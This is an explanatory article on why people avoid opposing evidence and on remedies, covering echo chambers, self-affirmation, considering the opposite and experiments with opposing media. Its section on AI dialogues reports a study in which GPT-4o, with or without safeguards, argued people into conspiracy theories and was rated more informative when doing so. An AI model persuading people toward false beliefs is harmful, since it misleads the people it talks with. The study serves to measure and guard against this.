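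The same applies to explanations. If a state with capital punishment has fewer murders than its neighbour, a supporter of the penalty will probably stop at the obvious explanation, while an opponent looks for another. If she finds a plausible one, the figures really give her less reason to believe in deterrence, because how far evidence supports a hypothesis depends partly on the alternatives a person knows of. Kelly also separates what to believe from how long to spend on an argument, which is a practical question. Having a plane to catch is a good reason to stop.

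According to *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021), this commits Kelly to the view that selective scrutiny is rational. That is harder to accept when a person knows that she has checked only one side. Suppose there are ten studies for rent control and ten against, and four in each group have a serious flaw that would take an hour per study to find. She checks only the ten that oppose her view, discards four, and counts ten studies to six in her favour. Every flaw she found is real, but if she had checked all twenty, she would have counted six to six. She can be fair without spending another ten hours on the rest if she assumes that her own side's studies have flaws about as often.

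In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), Jeremy Fantl defends the stronger position that people should not engage open-mindedly with arguments they know to be misleading. According to a review of the book, being open-minded in his sense includes being willing to be persuaded by an argument if one spends significant time on it, finds its steps compelling and cannot find a flaw. Fantl thinks that people can often know an argument is misleading without meeting this standard, and that a lack of expertise can even help. If someone with no training in statistics can't find the flaw in a technical argument that vaccines are useless, her failure is little evidence that the argument is sound, since she would probably miss the flaw anyway.

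Fantl also thinks that people whose minds are made up should sometimes refuse to engage, because engaging with a closed mind can be manipulative or ineffective. McCormick (2024) replies in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind* that this kind of engagement can be fruitful. Fantl answers in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* that it is difficult to help people change their minds while openly treating them as a problem to be managed. In reply to another critic, Nathan Ballantyne, he maintains that amateurs can sometimes be more immune to misleading arguments than experts.

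Fantl's permission applies only to people who know they are right. Someone who is confidently mistaken will think it applies to her too, and if she follows it, she will not encounter the arguments that could correct her.

Scott Alexander argues for not listening because he doubts his own judgement. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit catastrophes caused by the planets. Velikovsky convinced him completely, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other eccentric historians, who were nearly as persuasive and whose theories contradicted one another. Since most of them had to be wrong, he concluded that he could not judge arguments in this field, and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe.

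Probability theory supports him. Suppose he gives a strange theory a 5% chance of being true, and a well-written book would convince him 90% of the time whether its theory was true or false. Being convinced multiplies his odds by 0.9/0.9, which is 1, so he should stay at 5%. A trained historian might find 90% of true theories convincing but only 10% of false ones. If she also started at 5% and the book convinced her, her odds would rise ninefold, from 5:95 to 45:95, or about a 32% chance.

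Alexander limits the rule to famously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and in most other cases he trusts his own reasoning. He adds that society needs some people who follow arguments wherever they lead, because nobody else will notice when a basic belief is wrong. His rule also applies to both sides, so if the woman cannot tell good housing economics from bad, a persuasive article in favour of rent control should not make her any surer.

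### Bubbles and echo chambers

Alexander resolves his difficulty by trusting professors, but people can also learn to distrust professors. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that distrusting them is a different problem from not hearing them. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, he defines an epistemic bubble as a network that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. Someone who gets her news from friends she chose for their humor will miss whatever they miss. An echo chamber is a community whose shared beliefs give members reasons to distrust outsiders. Members may hear the other side every day and dismiss it.

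People in a bubble can become too confident because everyone they hear agrees with them. Nguyen gives the example of someone who believes in the Paleo diet and chooses advisers because they believe in it too. Their agreement should count for little, since he selected them for it. But a bubble is fairly easy to burst, because its members have no prior reason to reject outsiders when they hear them.

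In an echo chamber, hearing the other side can strengthen members' beliefs. If a leader warns his followers that the newspapers will call them a cult, and the newspapers do, the followers have some reason to trust him more because his prediction came true. Nguyen's real-life example is Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory that a pizza restaurant in Washington was the centre of a child trafficking ring. A believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no children and surrendered. Members of his forum decided that he was a paid actor.

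Nguyen thinks distrust can be justified. Nobody can check the work of every doctor or engineer, so everyone has to rely on signs of who deserves trust. He says he would distrust the moral judgment of anyone who supported therapy to change people's sexual orientation, and that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most people around him. Echo chambers misuse this practice by discrediting people simply for being outsiders. Someone raised in one may investigate new sources energetically and still be misled, because she judges them by what she has already learned there.

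The browsing studies described earlier found that Democrats and Republicans visit many of the same news sites. This counts against widespread bubbles, but Nguyen points out that it is not evidence about echo chambers, whose members can visit a site in order to sneer at it. His account gives little evidence of how common echo chambers are, since it relies largely on a 2008 study by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella of the radio host Rush Limbaugh and other conservative media. Nguyen also expects exposure to outside views to make matters worse in an echo chamber, whereas experiments with corrections have mostly found that people move slightly towards the evidence. Both may be true if national samples contain few people who distrust all outside sources.

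Nguyen argues that leaving an echo chamber would require a person to set aside her views about whom to trust and start again, giving every source an equal hearing. He calls this a social epistemic reboot and doubts that members would see any reason to attempt it. His one example of someone who managed it is Derek Black, whose father raised him as a white nationalist. Black began to change after a Jewish fellow student, Matthew Stevenson, invited him to Shabbat dinners, and later spent years rebuilding his beliefs.

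### Telling the two apart

The woman cannot tell just by asking herself whether she is saving time or protecting a belief, because people who reason towards a conclusion they want generally feel impartial. How she treats other material is better evidence.

If a supporter of rent control avoids opposing articles to save time, she should also skip poor articles on her own side. In Hart and colleagues' analysis, the average preference for agreeable material disappeared when the material came from novices or peers, which suggests that people do ignore weak sources on their own side. Celniker's participants, by contrast, marked down studies mainly when they knew that the result was unwelcome. A mild preference for her own side doesn't show that she is protecting her belief, since Montanari and Nunnari's model recommends one when two sources are equally reliable. But under that model, a reader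 who is 60% sure of her view should drop her own side's source once it errs more than 1.5 times as often as the other, and one who is 80% sure should drop it once it errs more than four times as often.

Someone protecting her time should also become more willing to look at opposing views when doing so takes less effort or offers more in return. The Facebook users who added opposing news pages from a list behaved this way, as did participants in older experiments who sought out opposing arguments they could use. But when Frimer and colleagues offered people a larger prize for reading the other side, most turned it down. Both options involved eight statements, so saving time hardly explains the choice.

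This test can mislead in both directions. Exley and Kessler's participants left useful information unread, apparently through inattention, even though one click would have earned them money. Payment can also outweigh dislike, so a person who reads an opposing article for $10 may still be averse to it. It would be more informative to measure how much more money people want for reading an opposing article than an agreeable one of the same length and quality.

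It also matters whether a reader skips a report because of its source's record or because of its conclusion. Suppose a research institute publishes two reports, one favourable to rent control and one unfavourable. If she distrusts the institute, she should skip both. If she reads only the favourable one, she is choosing by conclusion. She can guard against this by using a report's author and methods to decide whether it is worth her time before she learns what it found.

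It can be fair to doubt a source because of its conclusion, as when a thermometer reads 45 degrees in the snow. Nguyen's rule about conversion therapy works the same way, and is reasonable to the extent that he has strong independent grounds for his view. But a conclusion is a much weaker reason for doubt when it is the thing in dispute. To judge the landlords' paper fairly, the woman needs evidence that does not depend on who is right about rent control, such as whether the paper's past forecasts came true, whether it corrects its errors and whether it has ever printed something its owners would dislike.

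A person can fail all of these tests for reasons other than defending a belief. She may want to impress her friends, or sincerely think everyone on the other side is a fool. Failing them shows only that saving time is not the whole explanation.

### Muting and blocking

Social media users make these decisions about people as well as articles. If the woman is tired of housing policy, she can mute the words "rent control" and stop seeing arguments from both sides. If she mutes only the people who oppose it, she will still spend time on the subject but hear one side. In the 2019 browsing study, when news was bad for their own party, Democrats turned to other subjects and Republicans turned mainly to conservative outlets. The Democrats' response depended on which party the news embarrassed, so saving time doesn't fully explain it.

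Hertwig and colleagues advise people not to answer trolls and to block and report them. They define trolls by conduct, such as harassment and bullying, and by this standard a user should block an abusive ally as readily as an abusive opponent.

The Twitter experiments by Martel and colleagues can partly test whether people block others to protect their time or their beliefs. Users mostly blocked accounts from the opposing party. The Republican accounts' posts were more toxic, which might justify Democrats in blocking them but wouldn't justify Republicans in blocking Democratic accounts. In the survey version, the profiles had no posts, so people who blocked opponents were going by the party label.

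Blocking also saved these users little time. The experimental accounts had followed them, and on Twitter an account's posts do not normally appear in the feeds of the people it follows. Users who did nothing would seldom have seen the account again unless it replied to them.

Users may have had other reasons to block. Some probably expected abuse, which an opponent's party label may roughly predict if earlier opponents have been abusive. Others may not have wanted friends to see a political opponent listed among their followers. In a cleaner comparison, accounts from both parties would post the same insults and equally unreliable stories, and researchers would count how often users blocked accounts from their own party.

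## Helping people to face a challenge

If the woman who supports rent control would rather not read the study, someone could put it where she can't miss it or help her mind it less. Psychologists have tried the second approach with exercises, most of which take a few minutes. Some researchers measured whether people then chose to look at unwelcome information, and others measured whether people judged it fairly once they had seen it. An exercise may improve one without the other, because a person can open an article just to find fault with it.

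### Correcting the expected discomfort

An affective forecast is a prediction of one's own feelings, such as the woman's expectation that reading the study will be unpleasant. Dorison, Minson and Rogers (2019) checked such forecasts in five studies with 2,455 people, reported in *Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts*.

Minson, Dorison and Rogers (2019) describe the first study in *What Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz supporters have in common*. They ran it on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 with more than 200 Hillary Clinton voters, most of whom had avoided his speech. Participants predicted which emotions they would feel while watching the speech, and how strongly, then watched all 17 minutes and reported what they had felt. The experience was better than predicted for 61%, worse for 28% and exactly as predicted for 11%.

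The forecasts were also too gloomy when 400 liberals read arguments written by Trump supporters, and when liberals and conservatives watched speeches by senators from the other party. People had underestimated how much of the other side's case they would agree with. Other experiments have found that people misremember their forecasts as having matched what they later felt, so they may never notice the error.

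In their last two studies, Dorison and colleagues told participants about the earlier results before asking what they would be willing to watch or read. This reduced selective exposure by 24% to 34%. A person who had been 30 points more willing to hear her own side than the other would now be 20 to 23 points more willing. Minson stresses that people still preferred their own side.

The explanation takes a minute to read, so this remedy requires very little effort. But the team that proposed it also ran both tests. Participants made their choices soon after receiving the explanation, so the effect may fade. Telling people that others exaggerate their discomfort also hints at which choice the researchers want.

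### Thinking about something one values

Psychologists use the term self-affirmation for the exercise described earlier, in which people reflect on something they value about themselves before facing a challenge. In *Reducing Information Avoidance Through Affirmation*, Howell and Shepperd (2012) tested whether this makes people more willing to see a medical result.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-affirmation May Break Down Resistance to Medical Screening* describes three studies with about 100 students each. The students named a trait they valued, such as honesty or compassion. Some wrote about how they showed it themselves, and others about how a friend did. They all watched a video about an invented disorder that stops the body from processing nutrients, filled in an online risk calculator and chose whether to see their result.

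In the first study, students who had written about themselves avoided the result less often. In the second, students who had written about a friend avoided it more often when a high risk would mean a demanding follow-up examination than when it would mean an easy one. In the third, they avoided the result almost twice as often when the disorder had no treatment as when a pill could control it. Students who had written about themselves seldom avoided the result in the second or third study, whatever the follow-up or treatment.

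The earlier example of a woman with an even chance of having a disease shows how this could work. Being sure she was healthy felt like 10, being sure she was ill felt like 0, and not knowing felt like 8, so taking the test would lower how she felt from 8 to an average of 5. If affirmation raised the feeling of being sure she was ill from 0 to 6, the average after the test would be ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8, the same as not knowing. She could then take the test without expecting to feel worse, even if doctors had no treatment to offer. In two other experiments, self-affirmation made people expect a bad event to feel less unpleasant but didn't change their expectations about a good event.

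The second and third studies had roughly 25 students in each of four conditions, and the disorder was invented, so nobody could have had prior beliefs about it. The students decided within minutes of writing, so their choices are weak evidence of what a patient would do with a week to cancel an appointment.

There is weaker evidence that self-affirmation makes people judge a challenge more fairly. In *Accepting Threatening Information*, Sherman and Cohen (2002) reviewed studies of political debate, health risks and sports fans' reactions to wins and losses, and concluded that people respond more open-mindedly after affirming another source of self-worth. But the 2021 analysis by Lyons and colleagues, mentioned earlier, found no consistent effect. *Alcohol pictorial health warning labels* (2018) reports an experiment that tracked drinkers' eyes as they looked at pictures of alcohol-related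 illness on beer cans. It found no clear evidence that writing about an important value changed how much drinkers looked at the pictures or how defensively they reacted.

Self-affirmation may make people more open to a message without making them agree with it. Good, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Open-mindedness can decrease persuasion amongst adolescents*, had 125 older teenagers read about the health risks of too little exercise, some after a self-affirmation task, and concluded that being more open-minded can leave people less persuaded. A reader who becomes less defensive may weigh a warning properly and decide that it hardly applies to her, which researchers would record as a failure if they counted only agreement as success.

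Making the information less threatening may also help. Linh Vu, who led the 2023 analysis of wilful ignorance, suggests in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that people would less often avoid learning about the harm they cause if others put less moral pressure on them. She notes that researchers still need to test this systematically.

### Picturing the cost of not knowing

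Writing an essay about one's values takes time, and a patient may not see why a skin clinic is asking about her friendships. In *Evidence that Mental Contrasting Reduces Health Information Avoidance*, Yang, King and colleagues (2023) therefore tried an exercise about the illness itself. Mental contrasting means imagining a future and comparing it with the present. Here, people picture a future they fear and then something good in their lives that it would take away.

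Yang and colleagues randomly assigned 354 people recruited online to one of two exercises. The first group wrote a sentence or two about what they most feared would happen if they ignored their risk of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and then about what they could lose. The second group listed three reasons to learn their risk and three reasons not to, and rated each reason's importance. Everyone then read about the disease and completed a risk questionnaire. They could submit it without learning their risk, learn their risk, or learn their risk and ask for further information.

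In the first group, 12% chose not to learn their risk, compared with 23.4% in the second. The exercise did not lead people to ask for information beyond their basic result. Yang and colleagues suggest this was because its questions were about the danger of ignoring a risk and gave people no reason to study the subject further.

The comparison is demanding in one respect, because *Reducing Health-Information Avoidance Through Contemplation* (Howell and Shepperd, 2013) had found that people were more likely to learn their risk of heart disease if they first listed and rated reasons for seeking or avoiding it. But the second group also had to think of three reasons not to know, which may have persuaded some of them to decline.

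Yang and colleagues also removed 80 people who had written nonsense. This can undo the benefit of random assignment, because the two groups were writing about different things. When the researchers put these people back, the gap narrowed to 14.8% against 22.7%, a difference of about one person in 13. They had not preregistered the analysis. The questionnaire was only part of the experiment and nobody received a result, so the study can't show whether people who agree to look go on to see a doctor.

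### Picturing a world in which the belief is false

Writers in the rationalist community, a loose group of people who try to reason better using ideas from psychology and probability theory, give advice that addresses a different fear, that of being unable to live with the truth. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Leave a Line of Retreat* takes its title from the military strategist Sun Tzu, who advised generals to leave a surrounded enemy a way out. Yudkowsky advises people to picture in detail what they would do if a cherished belief were false, and to do this before they ask whether it is. They don't have to accept that the belief is false, only to see that they could live with it if it were.

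The woman might imagine telling her tenants' group that rent control has reduced the number of flats. She could picture two awkward meetings, followed by a campaign for housing benefits or more public housing, which would help the same people. If she had seen the study as a threat to everything she cares about, she may now see it as a threat to only one policy.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether picturing how they would cope makes people more willing to look at a challenge. The closest support is a 1998 finding by Gilbert and colleagues that people overestimate how long a bad event will upset them because they overlook their own ability to make sense of it and recover. The researchers called this oversight immune neglect. Academics, for example, expected to be unhappy for years if their university refused them a permanent post, but those who had been refused were about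 as happy as those who had not. Picturing how they would cope may help people correct this mistake in advance.

Research on mental contrasting gives a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's exercise. Yang and colleagues report that pleasant thoughts about the future, on their own, make people less likely to act. Their exercise made people more afraid of ignorance, whereas Yudkowsky's makes them less afraid of being wrong. After Yudkowsky's exercise, the woman might feel so much better that she sees no need to read the study. Researchers could test this by asking some people to picture coping and others to picture something unrelated, then offering everyone the same unwelcome article.

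Rationalists also pass on advice from academic psychology. A post on the community's forum LessWrong, *Review of studies says you can decrease motivated cognition through self-affirmation*, relied on Sherman and Cohen's review to recommend self-affirmation, though its writer acknowledged not having checked the studies.

### Expecting to explain oneself

People may think harder when they know they will have to justify their conclusions, a condition psychologists call accountability. In 1983 Philip Tetlock had participants read evidence from a murder trial in different orders. They gave too much weight to what they had read first unless they knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict. Learning this only afterwards did not prevent the error.

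The effect of having to justify an opinion also depends on the audience. In another of Tetlock's experiments that year, people wrote down their thoughts on disputed policies such as affirmative action. When they expected to justify themselves to someone whose politics they knew, they moved their opinions towards that person's. When they did not know the listener's politics, they considered more objections and acknowledged more points on both sides. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability reduces one-sided thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn of it before they make up their minds, and the audience should care about accuracy and hold views that they don't know.

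If the woman expects to report on rent control to her tenants' group, she may therefore read more one-sidedly than if she were reading only for herself. Reporting to a mixed panel of strangers should help, provided she hasn't already announced her opinion, because people who have committed themselves to a view tend to spend their effort defending it.

Accountability can likewise make people's search for information either more balanced or less balanced. In experiments that Eva Jonas, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and Dieter Frey reported in 2005, participants who advised a client searched more evenly than those deciding for themselves. Participants who had to decide on the client's behalf preferred supporting information, apparently because they wanted to look competent. Expecting to debate or explain an issue also led Canon's confident students and Kiil's participants, described earlier, to pay more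 attention to opposing arguments.

Accountability presumably affects people only while they expect to have to explain their reasoning. It is therefore more useful to a committee, which can require members to defend their reasoning before they vote, than to someone reading at home.

### Considering the opposite

A simpler remedy would be to ask people to be fair. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this by repeating the experiment on capital punishment in which each side had preferred the study that agreed with it. They asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They asked others to consider at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had found the opposite.

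Asking participants to be fair had no effect. They still favoured the study that agreed with them and said that their views had become stronger. Participants who considered the opposite did neither. People who are asked to be fair probably think they already are. Considering the opposite gives them something specific to do, and a reader who had dismissed a study because it covered only two cities may then notice that she would have accepted two cities if she had liked the result.

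Lord and colleagues found the same with questions about a stranger. People who want to know whether someone is an extravert tend to ask about parties and friends, consistent with the positive test strategy. When the materials made it easier to think of the stranger as a possible introvert, participants chose a more balanced set of questions. Asking them to be fair was again less effective.

The exercise can therefore affect both how people judge evidence and what evidence they ask for. Leung and Urminsky's reminder to think about the opposite search term, which nearly halved the gap in beliefs about caffeine, worked in much the same way. Their participants had little reason to protect a view about caffeine, so the technique may mainly help people who have failed to think of the alternative, while those who would rather not think of it can skip the exercise.

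People can also look for too many reasons why they might be wrong. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker studied hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew all along how something would turn out. Participants who had to list ten ways a historical war could have ended differently showed more of the bias than those who listed two. Ten were hard to find, and participants apparently took the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome had been likely. By the same logic, the woman would do better to look for two good reasons why she might be wrong than for ten.

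In *The Scout Mindset* (2021), the rationalist writer Julia Galef recommends the same check, which she calls the "selective sceptic test". Readers ask themselves how credible they would find a piece of evidence if it supported the other side. Of the rationalist community's suggestions for handling challenges, this one has the most direct experimental support, although Lord and colleagues' participants did it once, in a laboratory, with instructions in front of them.

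### Receptiveness and intellectual humility

Other researchers hope to make people more open in general, so that they don't need a reminder for each article. In 2020 Minson, Frances Chen and Catherine Tinsley published a questionnaire on receptiveness to opposing views, with items about whether opponents' arguments make a person angry or curious. People with high scores were more willing to look at the other side's material, paid closer attention to it and judged it more even-handedly. These findings compare people with different scores, so they don't show that anyone can become more receptive.

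The most practical training so far is for the person who presents the challenge. In a brief lesson, Michael Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) taught people to acknowledge what an opponent has said, mention points of agreement and use hedges such as "I think". Opponents found the replies these people wrote more receptive. If the woman's brother-in-law learned to do this, she might be more willing to discuss rent control with him.

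Researchers have also tried to increase intellectual humility. Tenelle Porter and Karina Schumann reported in 2018 that people who read that intelligence can grow became more humble about their knowledge, and in turn more open to learning from an opponent. In two experiments with 555 people in all, Igor Grossmann and colleagues (2021) had some participants keep a diary of the day's events in the third person, for a month in the first experiment and a week in the second. These participants reasoned about conflicts in their own lives with more humility and more attention to other viewpoints than those who wrote in the first person. A month is unusually long for an experiment in this field, but Grossmann and colleagues studied how people thought about quarrels with friends and colleagues and did not offer them opposing articles.

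One popular exercise is to have people explain step by step how a policy they support would work. When Philip Fernbach and colleagues tried this in 2013, many people found that they understood the policy less well than they had thought, and their opinions became more moderate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the procedure in three preregistered studies, published in 2021. People again lowered their estimates of their own understanding, but their opinions did not become more moderate. The woman might admit that she can't explain how rent control affects builders and still support it as strongly as before.

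### Conversations with AI that present counter-evidence

A believer may also reject counter-evidence because it doesn't address her reasons. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) proposes this explanation for belief in conspiracy theories, whose believers often know more details than the people who argue with them. A language model can respond to whatever evidence a believer brings up.

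Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence that the summary was true from 0 to 100. The researchers analysed only those who gave a rating of at least 50. Participants then had three rounds of conversation with the model, lasting about eight minutes. The researchers instructed the model to argue participants out of the theory or, for a control group, to discuss something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

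In two experiments with 2,190 believers, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 and 12.3 points more than the unrelated one did (d = 1.15 and 0.79). The effect sizes are large partly because the researchers kept only people in the upper half of the scale, which narrowed the spread of scores they divided by. The point differences are easier to interpret. A drop of that size would take someone from 80 to between 63 and 68, which still counts as believing. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the treatment group ended up below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

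The effect lasted much longer than that of most of the exercises above. When the researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months, belief had not risen again. The effect was still clear when they assumed that everyone who failed to answer had returned to their original opinion. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. The effect was smaller among people who called the theory extremely important to their beliefs, as a defence motive would predict, but it was still 5.8 points.

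In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two new experiments, changing one feature of the conversation at a time to find out which mattered. The table shows the average fall in belief.

| Version | People | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Original conversation | 333 | 10.9 |
| AI instructed to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| AI instructed to be brief | 137 | 13.8 |
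| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| AI instructed to persuade without facts or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Original conversation | 336 | 14.6 |
| One message written for the participant | 364 | 11.8 |
| Conversation on an unrelated subject | 203 | 1.4 |

Of the versions tested, only the one without facts was clearly weaker. There, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks. A single message that answered the participant's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of the full conversation. The first experiment could have missed differences of less than about six points, so a friendly tone or a neutral framing may still help a little.

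These results count against a strong version of the claim that people believe conspiracy theories because they want to. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds gave them a chance to prepare to resist, but it made no detectable difference. However, 77% of those who began above the midpoint in the second experiment's full conversation stayed at or above it. Participants who had found earlier counterarguments weak also changed less. In the 2024 data, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about revising beliefs in response to evidence changed more. But they answered it about 12 days after the conversation, and some may have described themselves as open-minded because they had recently changed their minds.

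What people are told may matter more than who tells them, but the evidence is mixed. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points in both groups, and belief in other claims that most experts reject, such as pseudoscientific ones, fell by about 5.

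In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI became 7 points less confident in the theories, and the drop was nearly twice as large among those who thought they were talking to a person. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to decide. The researchers had expected the AI to do better, and suggest that people may have grown warier of chatbots, especially about their health. They excluded 87 people who doubted that the human was real, but this did not seem to account for the difference.

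Conversations also helped with theories so new that few facts were available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to the AI lowered belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did (d = 0.38 and 0.37), and by about 6 points more than reading a list of the known facts. In the Trump conversations, the model argued less from evidence than it had about older theories, and more often said that it was too early to know.

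The later effects were mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a second gunman was caught near him. The odds of thinking that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second incident were about half as high among people who had discussed the first attempt with the AI as among the others. After the Kirk experiment, a similar follow-up about an attack on a Michigan church found no difference, though general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower.

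Being open to an AI's arguments doesn't always bring people closer to the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version had about the same effects. An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the increase to 4.6 points but left the reduction at 11 points. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused to promote the theories. Telling people that the AI had misled them, and correcting its false claims, brought their belief below where it had started.

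Participants rated the AI that argued for their theory as more informative and collaborative, and its arguments as stronger, than the AI that argued against it. Given the choice, many people might prefer the AI that misled them.

The experiments gave them no such choice. Most participants were doing paid surveys, and those in the 2026 follow-up had enrolled without knowing that the subject would be conspiracy theories. Few left once they found out. In the follow-up's second experiment, 18 of the 354 people in the full conversation dropped out, compared with 5 of the 208 in the unrelated one. So these studies mainly test whether people discount a challenge they have already agreed to hear. In 2024, Costello and colleagues thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a chatbot that disagrees with them.

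In the experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), researchers led some participants to see a chatbot as politically biased. Those participants found it less persuasive (d = −0.31) and were less willing to let an AI challenge their political or economic opinions again (d = −0.20). Someone who wants to avoid a challenge can easily find a reason to think any chatbot is biased.

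Rachel Berwald, a political scientist at UCLA, has designed a trial that measures avoidance directly. *Lab-in-the-field experiment in Brazil* (2026), the trial's registration, describes a plan to divide about 3,400 Brazilians into four groups. Three will learn to spot bias in their own news reading, from an interactive AI tutor, a scripted chatbot or a lesson without AI, and the fourth will do an unrelated task. The main outcome is which headlines participants choose from a list of left-wing, right-wing and moderate ones. Berwald also plans to track most participants' web browsing and question them again after two weeks. The April 2026 registration lists no results.

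## Putting opposing information in front of people

The exercises in the previous section try to change how people approach their sources. Researchers can also change what appears on people's screens. If the woman who supports rent control follows a landlords' newspaper on Facebook, its articles will appear among her friends' photographs whether or not she feels like reading them.

People in these experiments may look at the new material without changing their opinions, or change their opinions but return to their old sources when the payment or prompt ends. Most researchers distinguish opinions about policy from feelings about the other party. They often measure feelings with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Affective polarisation is the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the other.

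### Getting people to look

Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, recruited 37,494 American Facebook users for a survey. At the end, he randomly assigned each person to be offered up to four liberal news outlets to follow, such as MSNBC, up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News, or none. Of those offered outlets from the other political side, 48% followed at least one without being paid to, compared with 59% of those offered outlets from their own side.

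Levy also recorded some participants' browsing. Offering people opposing outlets raised visits to those outlets' websites by 79% over two weeks, from 1.7 visits to about 3. People who received no offer visited the matching outlets on their own side about 13 times.

People offered like-minded outlets saw 64 extra posts from them in the two weeks, while people offered opposing outlets saw only 31. This was partly because fewer people followed the opposing pages, but the largest part of the gap came from Facebook's ranking software, which showed people fewer posts from an opposing page even after they had followed it. Levy points out that the software responds to users' own behaviour. Someone who has skipped opposing articles in the past may therefore see fewer of them in future without making any further choice.

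In *The consequences of online partisan media* (2021), Andrew Guess, Pablo Barberá, Simon Munzert and JungHwan Yang studied 1,037 Americans around the 2018 midterm elections. They paid some participants to make Fox News their browser homepage and follow it on social media, and paid others to do the same with HuffPost, a left-leaning site. The outlet could match or oppose a participant's politics. Records of about 19 million web visits showed that people's news reading shifted as a result.

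Other researchers paid people to follow or read the other side, then checked whether they did. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) offered $11 to Democrats and Republicans who often used Twitter to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side. About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans accepted. Participants could earn up to $18 more by taking weekly quizzes. The account also posted a picture of an animal twice a day and deleted it before each quiz, so that only people who had been looking could identify the animal. About 62% of followers could answer every question about the messages, and half could name the animal.

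In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2025) used records from internet-connected televisions to find regular Fox News viewers. The 763 participants watched an average of 14 hours of the channel's evening programmes a week, according to Lempinen (2022) in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*. In September 2020, Broockman and Kalla paid about 40% of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. This group averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week. The researchers told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that the group answered an average of 12.4 of 15 quiz questions correctly.

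The longest experiment took place in Türkiye, where companies close to the government own most of the large news outlets. Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025, *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*) assigned government supporters to an anti-government outlet and government opponents to a pro-government one for seven months. They asked participants to follow the outlet on Facebook or Twitter, sent them three of its headlines a week through a phone app, and paid them for correct answers in optional monthly quizzes. About 77% followed their outlet at the start. Participants opened only 17% of the links in the app, and more of them said they read the outlet's stories mainly on social media than in the app.

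### What changed after people looked

In the Twitter experiment, opposing messages seem to have made Republicans more conservative. Bail and colleagues combined answers to ten policy questions into a seven-point scale. Republicans invited to follow the liberal account ended the month 0.12 points more conservative than those not invited. Democrats invited to follow the conservative account became 0.02 points more liberal, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

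Bail and colleagues also estimated how much the account shifted the views of Republicans who paid attention to it. The table shows these estimates, and its last column is the change multiplied by the number of people.

| Republicans assumed to have been affected | People | Change per person | People × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone invited | 316 | 0.12 | 38 |
| Those who followed the account all month | 181 | 0.19 | 34 |
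| Those who answered some quiz questions | 121 | 0.31 | 38 |
| Those who answered every quiz question | 53 | 0.60 | 32 |

The change per person appears to grow with attention, but the total change hardly varies. Bail and colleagues chose at random whom to invite, but could not choose who paid attention. For the last row, they in effect assumed that the account changed only the 53 people who answered every question, and divided the whole change among them. If it also changed less attentive followers, 0.60 is too high. The safest estimate is therefore 0.12 points, or about a ninth of a standard deviation.

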